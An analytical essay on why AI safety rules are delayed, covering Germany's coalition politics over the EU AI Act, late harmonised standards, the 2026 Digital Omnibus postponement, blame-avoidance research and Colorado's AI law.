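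Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. The deal went further than the joint paper by putting duties on general-purpose models into the law itself, with stricter duties for models that pose a systemic risk. In a statement after the vote, Germany's economy ministry (BMWK (2024)) claimed some credit for keeping these duties limited and simple. The ministry had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with what Germany had asked for.

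The coalition split over whether to accept the deal. Digital minister Wissing still opposed it in January 2024, with the member states' ambassadors due to vote on 2 February. The economy ministry (BMWK) says it shared the lead on the act with the justice ministry, whereas Reuters had named the digital ministry as its partner. If the ministry's account is right, Wissing had no formal responsibility for the law but could still keep the largest member state undecided until three days before the vote.

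On 30 January Wissing dropped his opposition, which allowed the government to agree on a position and vote yes, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a press report that he had become isolated among the coalition partners. Wissing said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies. But a source told Agence Europe that the text had changed little at the last minute, so any late concession was probably small.

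The ambassadors approved the act unanimously on the planned day, so the German dispute caused no measurable delay. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, and Marco Buschmann, the FDP's justice minister, then praised the act in the same official statement. Buschmann called it "a good day for innovation" and for fundamental rights. Another FDP minister had resisted the deal only days earlier, but once it was certain to pass, the party had more to gain by sharing the credit.

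### What an unresolved split does to Germany's vote

If Wissing had held out, Germany would probably have abstained. Wimmel's *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union* explains that coalition agreements usually require a minister to abstain in the Council if the partners can't agree. Officials in Brussels call this the "German vote". Süß's *Merz’ European Policy-making* (2026) defines it as being unable to take a position because the ministries have not agreed.

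This makes it easy for a dissenting partner to obstruct a law. Its refusal to agree is enough to stop Germany from voting in favour, so it doesn't have to persuade the other parties to oppose the law. For most Council laws, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the 65% population requirement.

Germany had 18.72% of the EU's population in March 2024. If it votes yes, the other supporters must represent another 46.28%, which is about 57% of everyone outside Germany. If it abstains, they must represent the full 65%, or about 80% of everyone outside Germany. A small coalition party in Berlin that forces an abstention can therefore make it much harder for the other 26 countries to pass a law.

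A single government still can't block the law. Opponents need at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the population, so Germany, France and Italy could not have stopped the AI Act without a fourth. The fourth could have been very small, because the three already represent well over that share.

The Council normally votes only when a majority is ready, since a rejected proposal has to start again. A German abstention is therefore most likely to cause a postponement. This happened to a law on companies' responsibility for their supply chains, in the same month as the AI Act vote. The FDP refused its consent, and the law would probably have failed without Germany's vote, so the Council postponed a vote planned for early February. After changes to the text, Italy dropped its resistance, and the law had enough support by mid-March. Germany still abstained but was outvoted.

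The same coalition dealt with two costly EU laws within weeks. The FDP objected to both but gave in only on AI. One possible reason is that the supply-chain law would have imposed visible costs on large German companies in many industries, while few German firms build the kind of model that triggers the AI Act's heaviest duties. But the AI Act's high-risk rules also affect many ordinary employers, and two cases are too few to tell whether the difference came from cost or from the personalities and bargains involved.

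The coalition also abstained on laws about platform work and forced labour, according to Table.Media's *German Vote* (2024). It agreed on packaging rules and carbon limits for trucks only at the last minute. A split can reduce Germany's influence even when it doesn't change the final vote. Guttenberg (2025), in *EU coordination*, points out that German representatives often can't speak on the substance until late in the talks, because the government hasn't settled its position.

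Germany's reputation for abstaining is partly exaggerated. Wimmel examined all Council votes by qualified majority between 2010 and 2023 and found that the majority outvoted Poland, Hungary and especially the United Kingdom more often than it outvoted Germany. He still considers Germany's record surprisingly poor, given that its size gives the Commission a strong reason to accommodate it, all its governing parties support the EU, and until 2021 its coalitions usually had only two partners, counting the allied CDU and CSU as one.

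Chancellor Friedrich Merz took office in May 2025 promising to end the German vote, and his government introduced new ways of coordinating European policy. But it still abstained in December 2025 on a plan to relax EU rules on genetic engineering. The research and agriculture ministries welcomed the plan, while the environment minister called it a serious mistake, according to Table.Media's *NGT* (2025). Germany abstained again in March 2026 on a proposal to let members of the European Parliament transfer their votes while on maternity leave (Table.Media's *Proxy voting* (2026)).

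Both abstentions are evidence against a simple link between coalitions and delays to costly rules. The genetic engineering plan would have removed restrictions, so abstaining withheld support for deregulation. The maternity proposal would have cost companies nothing. Like other vetoes, a split in a coalition can protect existing rules as well as delay new ones. Coalitions can also impose heavy costs when all the partners accept them.

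### Naming the national authorities

Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI Act authorities, but that alone doesn't show that coalitions cause delay. Coalitions govern most EU countries, so they would make up most of the late governments even if they were no slower than others.

Suppose that 21 of the 27 governments were coalitions and 6 were single-party governments, and that two thirds of each group missed the deadline. Coalitions would then make up 14 of the 18 late governments, even though the type of government made no difference. With only six single-party governments, one more or one fewer late government would also change that group's rate by 17 percentage points. Comparing designation dates would therefore provide weak evidence, whichever group was late less often.

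Even an exact designation date for Germany would be hard to interpret. The three-party coalition broke up in November 2024, and Merz became chancellor about three months before the deadline. The gap between the two governments could explain a late designation even if neither had an internal dispute. Coalitions may break up more often than single-party governments and take longer to replace, but that is a different cause of delay from partners arguing over who pays.

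The time a government takes to name an authority is also an imperfect measure of delay over costly safety measures. The choice decides which ministry or agency gains staff and power, while most of the duties on companies come from the AI Act. Two ministries may both want the job, or neither may want to pay for it, and this can happen even when a single party governs. Records of when each ministry objected, and to what, would be better evidence than the dates on which governments named their authorities.

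## Rules that wait for technical standards: the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act states its high-risk duties in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. The committee that writes the standards fell more than a year behind, so even a member state that named its authority on time could not have told companies exactly how to meet the duties. Companies could then argue for delaying the duties, whether or not they also objected to the cost.

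### From the law to the standard

The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system reach an appropriate level of accuracy. To meet this requirement, a company that sells software for sorting job applications must decide which errors to count, which groups of applicants to test the software on, and what records to keep for the authority.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that answers such questions. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, an AI system that follows it is legally presumed to comply, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. A company can comply in another way, but then it must justify its own method.

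CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC set up a committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the committee's members as experts from industry, society and academia who join through their national standards bodies. The standards for high-risk systems cover subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that the small-business association SMEunited wanted standards and official guidance to be available before the duties for high-risk systems applied. This request is reasonable because a firm that guesses what the Act requires may pay for its own method and then pay again if the standard requires a different one. Large companies can hire lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act, but few small ones can.

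The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. The expected delivery date then moved several times.

| When | What happened | Delivery date expected at that point |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays | No new date yet |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC confirms that the standards will be late | 2026 |
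| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request | August 2026 |
| Late 2025 | The first mature drafts are ready for public comment | Second half of 2026 |

The European Commission's later request mentions the September 2024 report and set a new deadline because the subject was complex and novel. Euronews (2025) reported the delay to 2026 but gave the earlier deadline as August 2025 rather than April 2025.

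The new deadline fell in the same month that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin. The original timetable had given companies about 15 months between receiving the standards and having to obey the law, but from mid-2025 the Commission's timetable gave them almost none. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, the postponed start date of 2 December 2027 leaves companies about 11 months. The postponement therefore roughly matches the delay in the standards and doesn't give companies more time to prepare than the EU first planned, which supports the official reason for it.

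### Why the committee was late

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The standards are complex, the organisations that write them have limited resources, and the timetable was tight from the start. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most diverse standards committees Europe has had, so consulting everyone and reaching consensus takes a long time.

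The first deadline was very ambitious by the normal pace of standards work. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites figures from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a worldwide standards body, which took an average of 87 months to develop a standard in 1991. By 1999, it completed a fifth of its standards in under three years. JTC 21 had 23 months to write a whole set, and the EU did not publish the final text of the AI Act until 14 months into that period.

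Requiring consensus slows the work because a committee has to hear each serious objection and try to resolve it. The organisations could save time by listening to fewer people, but critics already doubted that the process was open enough. The complainant in a European Ombudsman case had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on JTC 21. Public comments also take time to answer. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), explains that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body.

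In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. According to the law firm CMS, they cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. A new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

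### A model of two competing proposals

Large committees and difficult subjects would slow the work even if nobody had money at stake. Farrell and Simcoe model a further cause, in which each side holds out for its own proposal. Their model is a war of attrition like the one over budgets, except that waiting helps to pick the better proposal.

Two sponsors each offer a proposal, and only the sponsor knows how good its own proposal is. If a proposal of quality q becomes the standard, its sponsor receives W × q and the other receives L × q. W is larger than L because the winner doesn't have to redesign its products, for instance, or because it can charge others for using its patents. The model measures this advantage as

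v = (W − L)/L,

which Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest. If v is 0.5, a sponsor gains 50% more from a proposal when it is the sponsor's own.

Neither side earns anything until one concedes. As in the budget model, a sponsor stops holding out when the cost of waiting a moment longer equals what it might gain:

r × L × G = h × (W − L) × q.

As before, r is the interest rate and h is the rate at which the rival concedes. G is the expected quality of the rival's proposal, so the left side is what a sponsor loses by postponing the payoff from conceding. A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal wins.

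How long this takes depends on the weaker proposal, because its sponsor is the one who concedes. Suppose, for example, that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The wait is then −(v/r) × ln(1 − q²), where q is the quality of the weaker proposal. The table uses an interest rate of 10% a year.

| Quality of the weaker proposal | Wait if v = 0.1 | Wait if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
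| 0.2 | Half a month | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 61 months |

If vested interest is five times as large, the wait is five times as long. The wait is longest when both proposals are good, even though the choice between them then matters least to everyone else.

Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral person can often improve on this by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. In the example with v = 0.5, the best time to choose is after 17 months. If neither sponsor has conceded by then, both proposals must be in the better half, and the chance of a better choice no longer justifies further delay. An agency could take this role by promising to accept whatever industry agrees on before a deadline, and to decide for itself if industry does not agree.

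The Commission had a similar option, because the AI Act lets it write "common specifications" when harmonised standards are late. In April 2025, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives. If the committee's members had expected the Commission to use this power on a fixed date, they would have had less reason to hold out. But the Commission would have needed enough technical staff to write usable specifications.

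The model leaves out compromise, which is often possible in AI standards. For example, a committee that can't agree on one way to test for bias could allow two. Farrell and Simcoe explain that companies seldom settle such disputes with money because payments between competitors could break antitrust law, and because companies might submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them.

### What happened when Internet standards became valuable

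Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether commercial interests slow committees down. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. Academics and government researchers made up much of its membership in the early 1990s, but the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001.

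Each of the IETF's specialised groups must reach a "rough consensus" before it can publish a document. Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 and counted the days from the first version to the last. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list that had company addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Groups with more companies might also have been slower because they worked on harder problems. Simcoe therefore compared the standards with other IETF documents, which contain information or experimental ideas but aren't endorsed as standards. These documents come from the same groups and go through the same procedure, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial conflict causes delay, it should slow the standards more than these documents.

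Standards took 774 days on average, and non-standard documents took 595. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation widened the gap between the two by 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight months of extra delay. The estimate varies with the method.

| Method | Days per percentage point | Standard error |
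|---|---|---|
| Standards compared with other documents | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| The same, using only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| The same, also allowing for lasting differences between groups | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Allowing for drafts that switch from one type to the other | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The estimate of eight months combines two effects. In the main comparison, groups with more companies produced standards more slowly and published other documents faster, by 3.3 days per point. Only a little over half of the 7.8 days therefore comes from slower standards. Simcoe's method counts both effects because it treats the other documents as a guide to how fast a group would have worked without conflict. Someone who doubts that assumption might prefer the estimate for standards alone, which implies about four months.

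Other results also suggest that commercial interests played a part. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications that companies sell, and smaller or absent for the basic protocols underneath, which were settled before companies got involved. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer relative to other documents, perhaps because these authors had fewer concessions to offer. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Simcoe allowed for lasting differences between groups.

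The extra time may have produced better standards, as Simcoe points out, and he did not measure its costs and benefits for users. His study also concerns standards that help products work together, whereas JTC 21 writes standards for complying with a law. Its members may still disagree for commercial reasons, since a company saves money if the standard resembles its existing procedures. But Smith's reasons for the delay would apply even without such conflict, and estimating how much each contributed would require a comparison like Simcoe's. The average Internet standard took about 25 months, two months more than JTC 21 originally had for all of its standards together.

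### How the EU postponed the duties

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the European Commission to suspend important parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused, but on 19 November it proposed a postponement in a bill that would change several parts of the Act at once. In that bill, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission cited missing standards and guidance, and delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that check AI systems. It argued that companies and public authorities would face much higher costs if the duties began anyway.

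The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's confirmation that standards or other support, such as guidelines, were available. The duties would begin six months after confirmation for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI built into products such as medical devices. If the Commission never gave its confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for products.

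This arrangement would have given some committee members a reason to work slowly. When the duties had a fixed start date, a late standard hurt the companies that needed it. Under the proposal, a month's delay in the standards could mean another month without the duties. For example, if the Commission had confirmed the standards at the end of 2026, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun in mid-2027. Confirming them five months later would have pushed the start to the final date in December.

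The Council and Parliament replaced the proposed link to technical standards with fixed dates, as the lobby group CCIA Europe had also asked. They used the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so companies may get more time than under the proposal, but delaying the standards can't gain anyone further time unless legislators change the law again. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament did so on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

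According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators hoped to agree in late April but failed because of a dispute over Annex I, the Act's list of EU product safety laws. Makers of products already covered by those laws didn't want to meet two sets of requirements. In March, business groups had written to the Council and Parliament asking them to regulate AI in such products through the existing laws. A European doctors' organisation worried that changes to these laws, including those on medical devices, could leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect.

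The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law protects people at least as well. It also amends the EU's machinery regulation, which the November proposal would not have changed. The dispute was therefore about which law would apply to certain products, and both sides had already accepted a postponement.

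Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication, three days before the law came into force. The law delayed the duties for AI in products, which would have begun in August 2027, by 12 months, and those for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

### The case against the postponement

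Consumer groups, trade unions and civil society organisations opposed the proposal. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and said the changes went far beyond "targeted modification". When the Commission asked the public for evidence, several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk duties, while NGOs and individual citizens saw no need for one. According to Niestadt, small and medium-sized firms asked for more guidance and support and for simpler compliance, rather than changes to the law.

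Critics also objected to how the Commission prepared the bill. Francine Cunningham was right that it had skipped its usual impact assessment. The Commission called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could usefully compare. But she was wrong that it had skipped consultation altogether. The Commission received 718 responses in a first round and 513 in a second, which lasted only four weeks, and 106 small firms answered a separate survey.

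The Commission's claim that there was nothing to compare is hard to accept, because interested groups wanted different timetables. The telecoms industry wanted the duties to start a year after the standards arrived, CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates, and NGOs wanted to keep the original timetable. An impact assessment could have compared the costs of these options and the number of people each would leave without protection, though it might still have supported a postponement.

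The late standards also can't justify everything in the bill. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and that dropping the requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI would save more, €222.75 million. That requirement had little to do with the missing standards. The Commission argued that a single duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones, which may be true but is not a reason to rush the change.

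The Council and Parliament accepted some of the criticism. They kept a weaker duty for companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Commission had wanted to give this task to governments and itself. The Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules, but the Council and Parliament kept a simplified form of it. Data protection authorities and civil society groups had opposed both of the Commission's changes.

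### A deadline and a new ban

The law postponing the high-risk duties took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, whereas the AI Act itself had taken more than three years. One reason for the difference was that the duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 without a new law. Even supporters of strict rules had reason to worry about duties beginning without standards and, in some countries, without an authority to supervise them.

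The speed could also reflect broad agreement. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, which includes employers, trade unions and other groups, supported matching the start date to the standards. But the parties disagreed about Annex I and settled that dispute soon after the failed talks in April. Mondaq's account mentions pressure to finish before the original date. The deadline therefore probably helped, although we can't tell from one case how long the same talks would have taken without it.

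During negotiations on the same law, the institutions added to the Commission's proposal a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and a ban on systems that generate material showing the sexual abuse of children. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a year before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

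Such images had already harmed identifiable people, and the law's preamble describes these people, especially women and children, as victims of violence and abuse. Few companies would publicly defend an app that undresses people in photographs. By contrast, someone rejected by a flawed hiring system may never learn of the flaw, and the company that made the system can present its objections to the rules as a concern about paperwork.

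The ban also costs respectable companies money, because it covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such images and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" is about as vague as an "appropriate level" of accuracy.

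Legislators therefore sometimes let a duty take effect before detailed standards were ready. They accepted some uncertainty about the ban because the harm was visible and hardly anyone opposed the ban. The high-risk duties are harder to apply without standards because they require documentation and checks for many kinds of product. The lack of standards and weaker public pressure probably both contributed to the later start date for these duties.

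### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act used a different process for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A Code of Practice describes how their developers can meet the Act's duties until harmonised standards exist. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting in September 2024, including model developers, other companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The model developers also met them in separate workshops.

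The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began on 2 August. Developers had little time to adapt to the final text, but they had seen three drafts since November 2024.

Some changes between drafts reduced the burden on developers. Early drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this assessment optional, and civil society groups protested. The final Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It also requires them to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly reverses the third draft's change.

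Under the final Code, these developers should also have outside evaluators test a model before release. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception is practical while there are few evaluators, but it weakens what could have been one of the Code's more expensive requirements.

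The Code's ten-week delay was short compared with that of the harmonised standards. The experts who wrote the Code could listen to objections and then decide, much like the neutral person in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that the experts chose on the merits rather than at random. The Commission could also have issued its own common rules if no adequate Code had been ready by 2 August. But writing the Code was easier than JTC 21's task, because the Code covered fewer companies and left many technical details open.

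A developer that disliked the final code could refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but couldn't block it. The developer still had to meet the duties in the Act and find its own way to show that it complied. The Act also allowed the Commission to make a code valid throughout the EU, including for companies that had not signed it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that legislators remove that power.

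## How avoiding blame produces delay

When the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, legislators could cite the missing technical standards, a reason that was hard to criticise. Politicians need such reasons because voters may dislike a postponement as much as a rule. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

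Some election results fit this idea. Howard Bloom and Douglas Price found in 1975 that American voters turned against the president's party in congressional elections after the economy declined, but did not reward it in the same way after the economy improved. Later studies haven't always found this difference.

Suppose a rule would give 100,000 voters $100 each and cost 60,000 others $100 each. If gains and losses affected people's votes equally, a legislator would gain support by voting for the rule. But if losses affect votes twice as strongly, the 60,000 losers count for as much as 120,000 winners, and the legislator does better by leaving the law unchanged. Repealing the rule after it had taken effect would be even riskier, because the 100,000 would then be the losers. Negativity bias therefore tends to keep existing law in place, but it protects a safety rule only if people notice what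 they would lose without it.

### Which strategies cause delay

The simplest way to avoid blame for a vote is to prevent it, a strategy Weaver calls "agenda limitation". A committee chair who never schedules a safety bill spares colleagues from having to side with either the companies that would pay for it or the voters who want it.

Politicians can also hand a decision to an agency, an expert panel, a court or another level of government. Weaver calls this "passing the buck". Handing off a decision usually takes time. For example, someone has to appoint a panel and wait for its report. A government can also leave a new technology to existing regulators, as the United Kingdom has largely done with AI.

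Policymakers can speed up a policy by giving up a later decision and letting the law work automatically. In 1972, for example, the US Congress tied future increases in public pensions to inflation. Pensions could then rise without another vote, although legislators lost a regular chance to claim credit for raising them. Similarly, if a safety rule has a fixed start date, its costs can begin without a second vote.

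Blaming a scapegoat makes a delay less damaging for the politicians who caused it, although it doesn't stop a bill. After talks fail, each party can blame the other, and both can blame lobbyists.

Politicians act faster when one side of a dispute becomes clearly popular and its former opponents join it. Weaver calls this "jumping on the bandwagon". Politicians can also rush to abandon a policy, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he championed a moratorium on state AI laws and then voted to remove it.

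### Who gets the blame when there is no rule

Developers can trace a rule's cost to the legislators who voted for it, but blame for an accident is harder to place. If no rule existed, voters could blame the developer, the user, a hacker, a regulator, or any legislator who might have acted earlier. Each legislator's share of the blame is then small, partly because legislators decide as a group.

A simple inequality shows how this affects a legislator who cares only about blame. That legislator supports a rule if

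p × e × s × L > c.

Here c is the blame for the rule's cost, and L is the total public anger that an accident would cause. The chance of an accident during the legislator's time in office is p, and the chance that the rule would prevent it is e. The fraction of the anger that would fall on this legislator for opposing the rule is s.

For example, if c is 1, L is 100, p is 4%, e is 50% and s is 10%, the left side is 0.2, so the legislator opposes the rule. Now suppose a serious accident happens elsewhere. The legislator raises p to 10% and expects voters to remember who blocked a rule after such a clear warning, so s rises to 50%. The left side is now 2.5, so opposing the rule has become the riskier choice. If only p had risen, the left side would be 0.5 and the legislator would still oppose the rule.

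An accident therefore makes inaction politically dangerous mainly when voters can connect the two. Hinterleitner (2020), in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, explains that a government's opponents must convince the public both that a loss occurred and that the government was responsible for it. This is difficult when many institutions stand between a minister and the event.

Even then, the government may not adopt a costly rule. According to Hinterleitner, politicians in the middle of a controversy mostly try to change how the public sees it. They can also open an inquiry or propose a largely symbolic reform, which answers the charge of inaction without burdening anyone much.

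Harm that appears slowly may not produce a turning point for decades. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* (Twight, 1991) studies asbestos policy in the United States. People knew about the dangers by the mid-1930s at the latest, yet the federal government mainly promoted the industry until well into the 1970s. Asbestos diseases appear many years after exposure, so the harm was hard to connect to a political decision. Twight argues that members of Congress openly claim credit for helping an industry while the public knows little about the harm, become more discreet as specialists learn about it, and begin to avoid blame when they can no longer hide the harm.

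Some harms from AI could be noticed quickly and others slowly. Politicians would probably have to answer within days for an AI-enabled cyberattack on hospitals, but biased AI decisions about loans could continue for years before enough people noticed to hold politicians responsible.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can escape blame by letting someone else decide. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decision-maker, a possible delegate and two receivers. The decision-maker could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decision-maker and the delegate and 1 for each receiver. In the main version, the decision-maker could also pass the choice to the delegate, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair division.

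The receivers stated beforehand how they would respond to each possible outcome. The computer then picked one of them, who could pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from other group members. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure blame. In another version, the decision-maker could pass the choice to a computerised die instead of a person. The table shows the average deductions after an unfair division.

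| Version | Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from the decision-maker | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | The decision-maker | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main version | The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Version with a die | The decision-maker | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Version with a die | The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating the choice to another person reduced the decision-maker's punishment by more than two thirds. Leaving it to a die roll reduced the punishment by only about a third, perhaps because receivers can't hold a die responsible.

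The decision-makers seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when receivers couldn't punish, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. In a version with ten rounds, decision-makers delegated more as they gained experience, from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Receivers went on punishing in much the same way, so they didn't learn to blame decision-makers for delegating.

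The experiment doesn't measure delay, because the delegate decided immediately. The receivers also knew exactly who had made each choice, which voters seldom do. The result supports Weaver's argument that people hand decisions to others to avoid blame, but not the further claim that this slows down laws.

Blame can shift even when the delegate has no real choice. In a variation on the experiment, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that decision-makers escaped some punishment by delegating to a person who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. If voters react the same way, a politician could escape some blame by delegating the decision to an expert panel that has no power to recommend a strict rule.

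In an experiment reported in *Receiving Credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022), receivers could reward people instead of punishing them. They gave the decision-maker a larger reward for choosing the fair division himself than for leaving that choice to a delegate. A politician who delegates a popular decision can therefore expect to lose some credit. This suggests that delegation makes political sense mainly when blame is the greater concern, as Weaver expects with costly rules.

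Having someone else announce a decision is less effective for avoiding blame than having someone else make it. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told receivers about an unfair division. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson broke the news. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message.

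Oliver James and colleagues (2016) studied a more realistic case in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*. They asked about 1,000 people in England how much they blamed local politicians for badly maintained streets, after giving different groups different information about who managed the work. People blamed the politicians less when told that a unit inside the local government managed it than when told that the politicians managed it themselves. Naming a private contractor did not reduce the blame. The public may think that politicians who choose a contractor remain responsible for its work.

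### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, so the companies and their auditors are left to do the checks.

Warnings about AI were prominent that month, and Congress had no bill ready. The accord let Trump show that he had acted, but it imposed no legal duty on anyone. If a company later causes a disaster, he can say that the company broke its promise or that its auditor missed the problem. Avoiding blame can therefore lead to a quick agreement while a binding rule is still delayed.

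But the accord may not protect Trump much. The study of English streets suggests that voters don't necessarily excuse a politician who relies on a private company, and a presidential appointee would connect Trump more closely to any failure. He had also openly opposed binding restrictions, so he may have preferred a voluntary accord simply because he thought regulation would hold companies back.

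### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI systems that affect important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Companies using such systems would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, review their systems every year, and let people appeal decisions (The Sum & Substance, *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). Violations could have cost up to $20,000 each.

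In a letter attached to the law, Polis complained of its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect (Pluribus News, *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*). He had already told reporters that he was comfortable with the bill because its duties would not begin until 1 February 2026, which left "ample time" for changes (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

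The late start date let Polis avoid choosing between two groups. A veto would have angered those who wanted protection from discrimination, while an early start would have angered the companies that had to pay. By signing a law that started late and recording his doubts, he gave supporters a victory and told the companies he would try to reduce their costs. In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise the law, according to The Colorado Sun.

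An attempt to revise Colorado's AI law failed in May 2025. That month Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet and other prominent Democrats asked the legislature to postpone the law, according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025). A last-minute bill to delay it also failed. Polis had meanwhile endorsed a federal pause on state AI laws, as Westword's *Colorado Is Pumping the Brakes on First-of-Its-Kind AI Regulation* noted. A federal pause would have taken the decision away from Colorado.

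The legislature returned to the subject in August 2025, during a six-day special session held mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget. Legislators, consumer advocates and technology companies seemed close to a deal on a Sunday evening, but it had collapsed by the next morning. They disagreed over proposed changes that would have made AI developers jointly liable with the companies that use their systems for any resulting discrimination, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). Legislators then postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

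The sponsors blamed the technology companies. Rodriguez said business, labour and consumer groups had come together but "big tech" disliked the liability, according to Denver7's *Colorado's special session comes to dramatic end with collapse of AI deal* (2025). Representative Brianna Titone, who withdrew her name from the bill after it became only a postponement, said the companies "don't want to be responsible", according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

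The companies probably helped defeat the deal, but they had no vote in the legislature. Democrats held majorities in both chambers and could have passed the liability rule if enough Democrats had supported it and the governor had been willing to sign. The opposition also went beyond large technology companies, since the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the provision "harmful". The sponsors' focus on "big tech" drew attention away from divisions within their own party.

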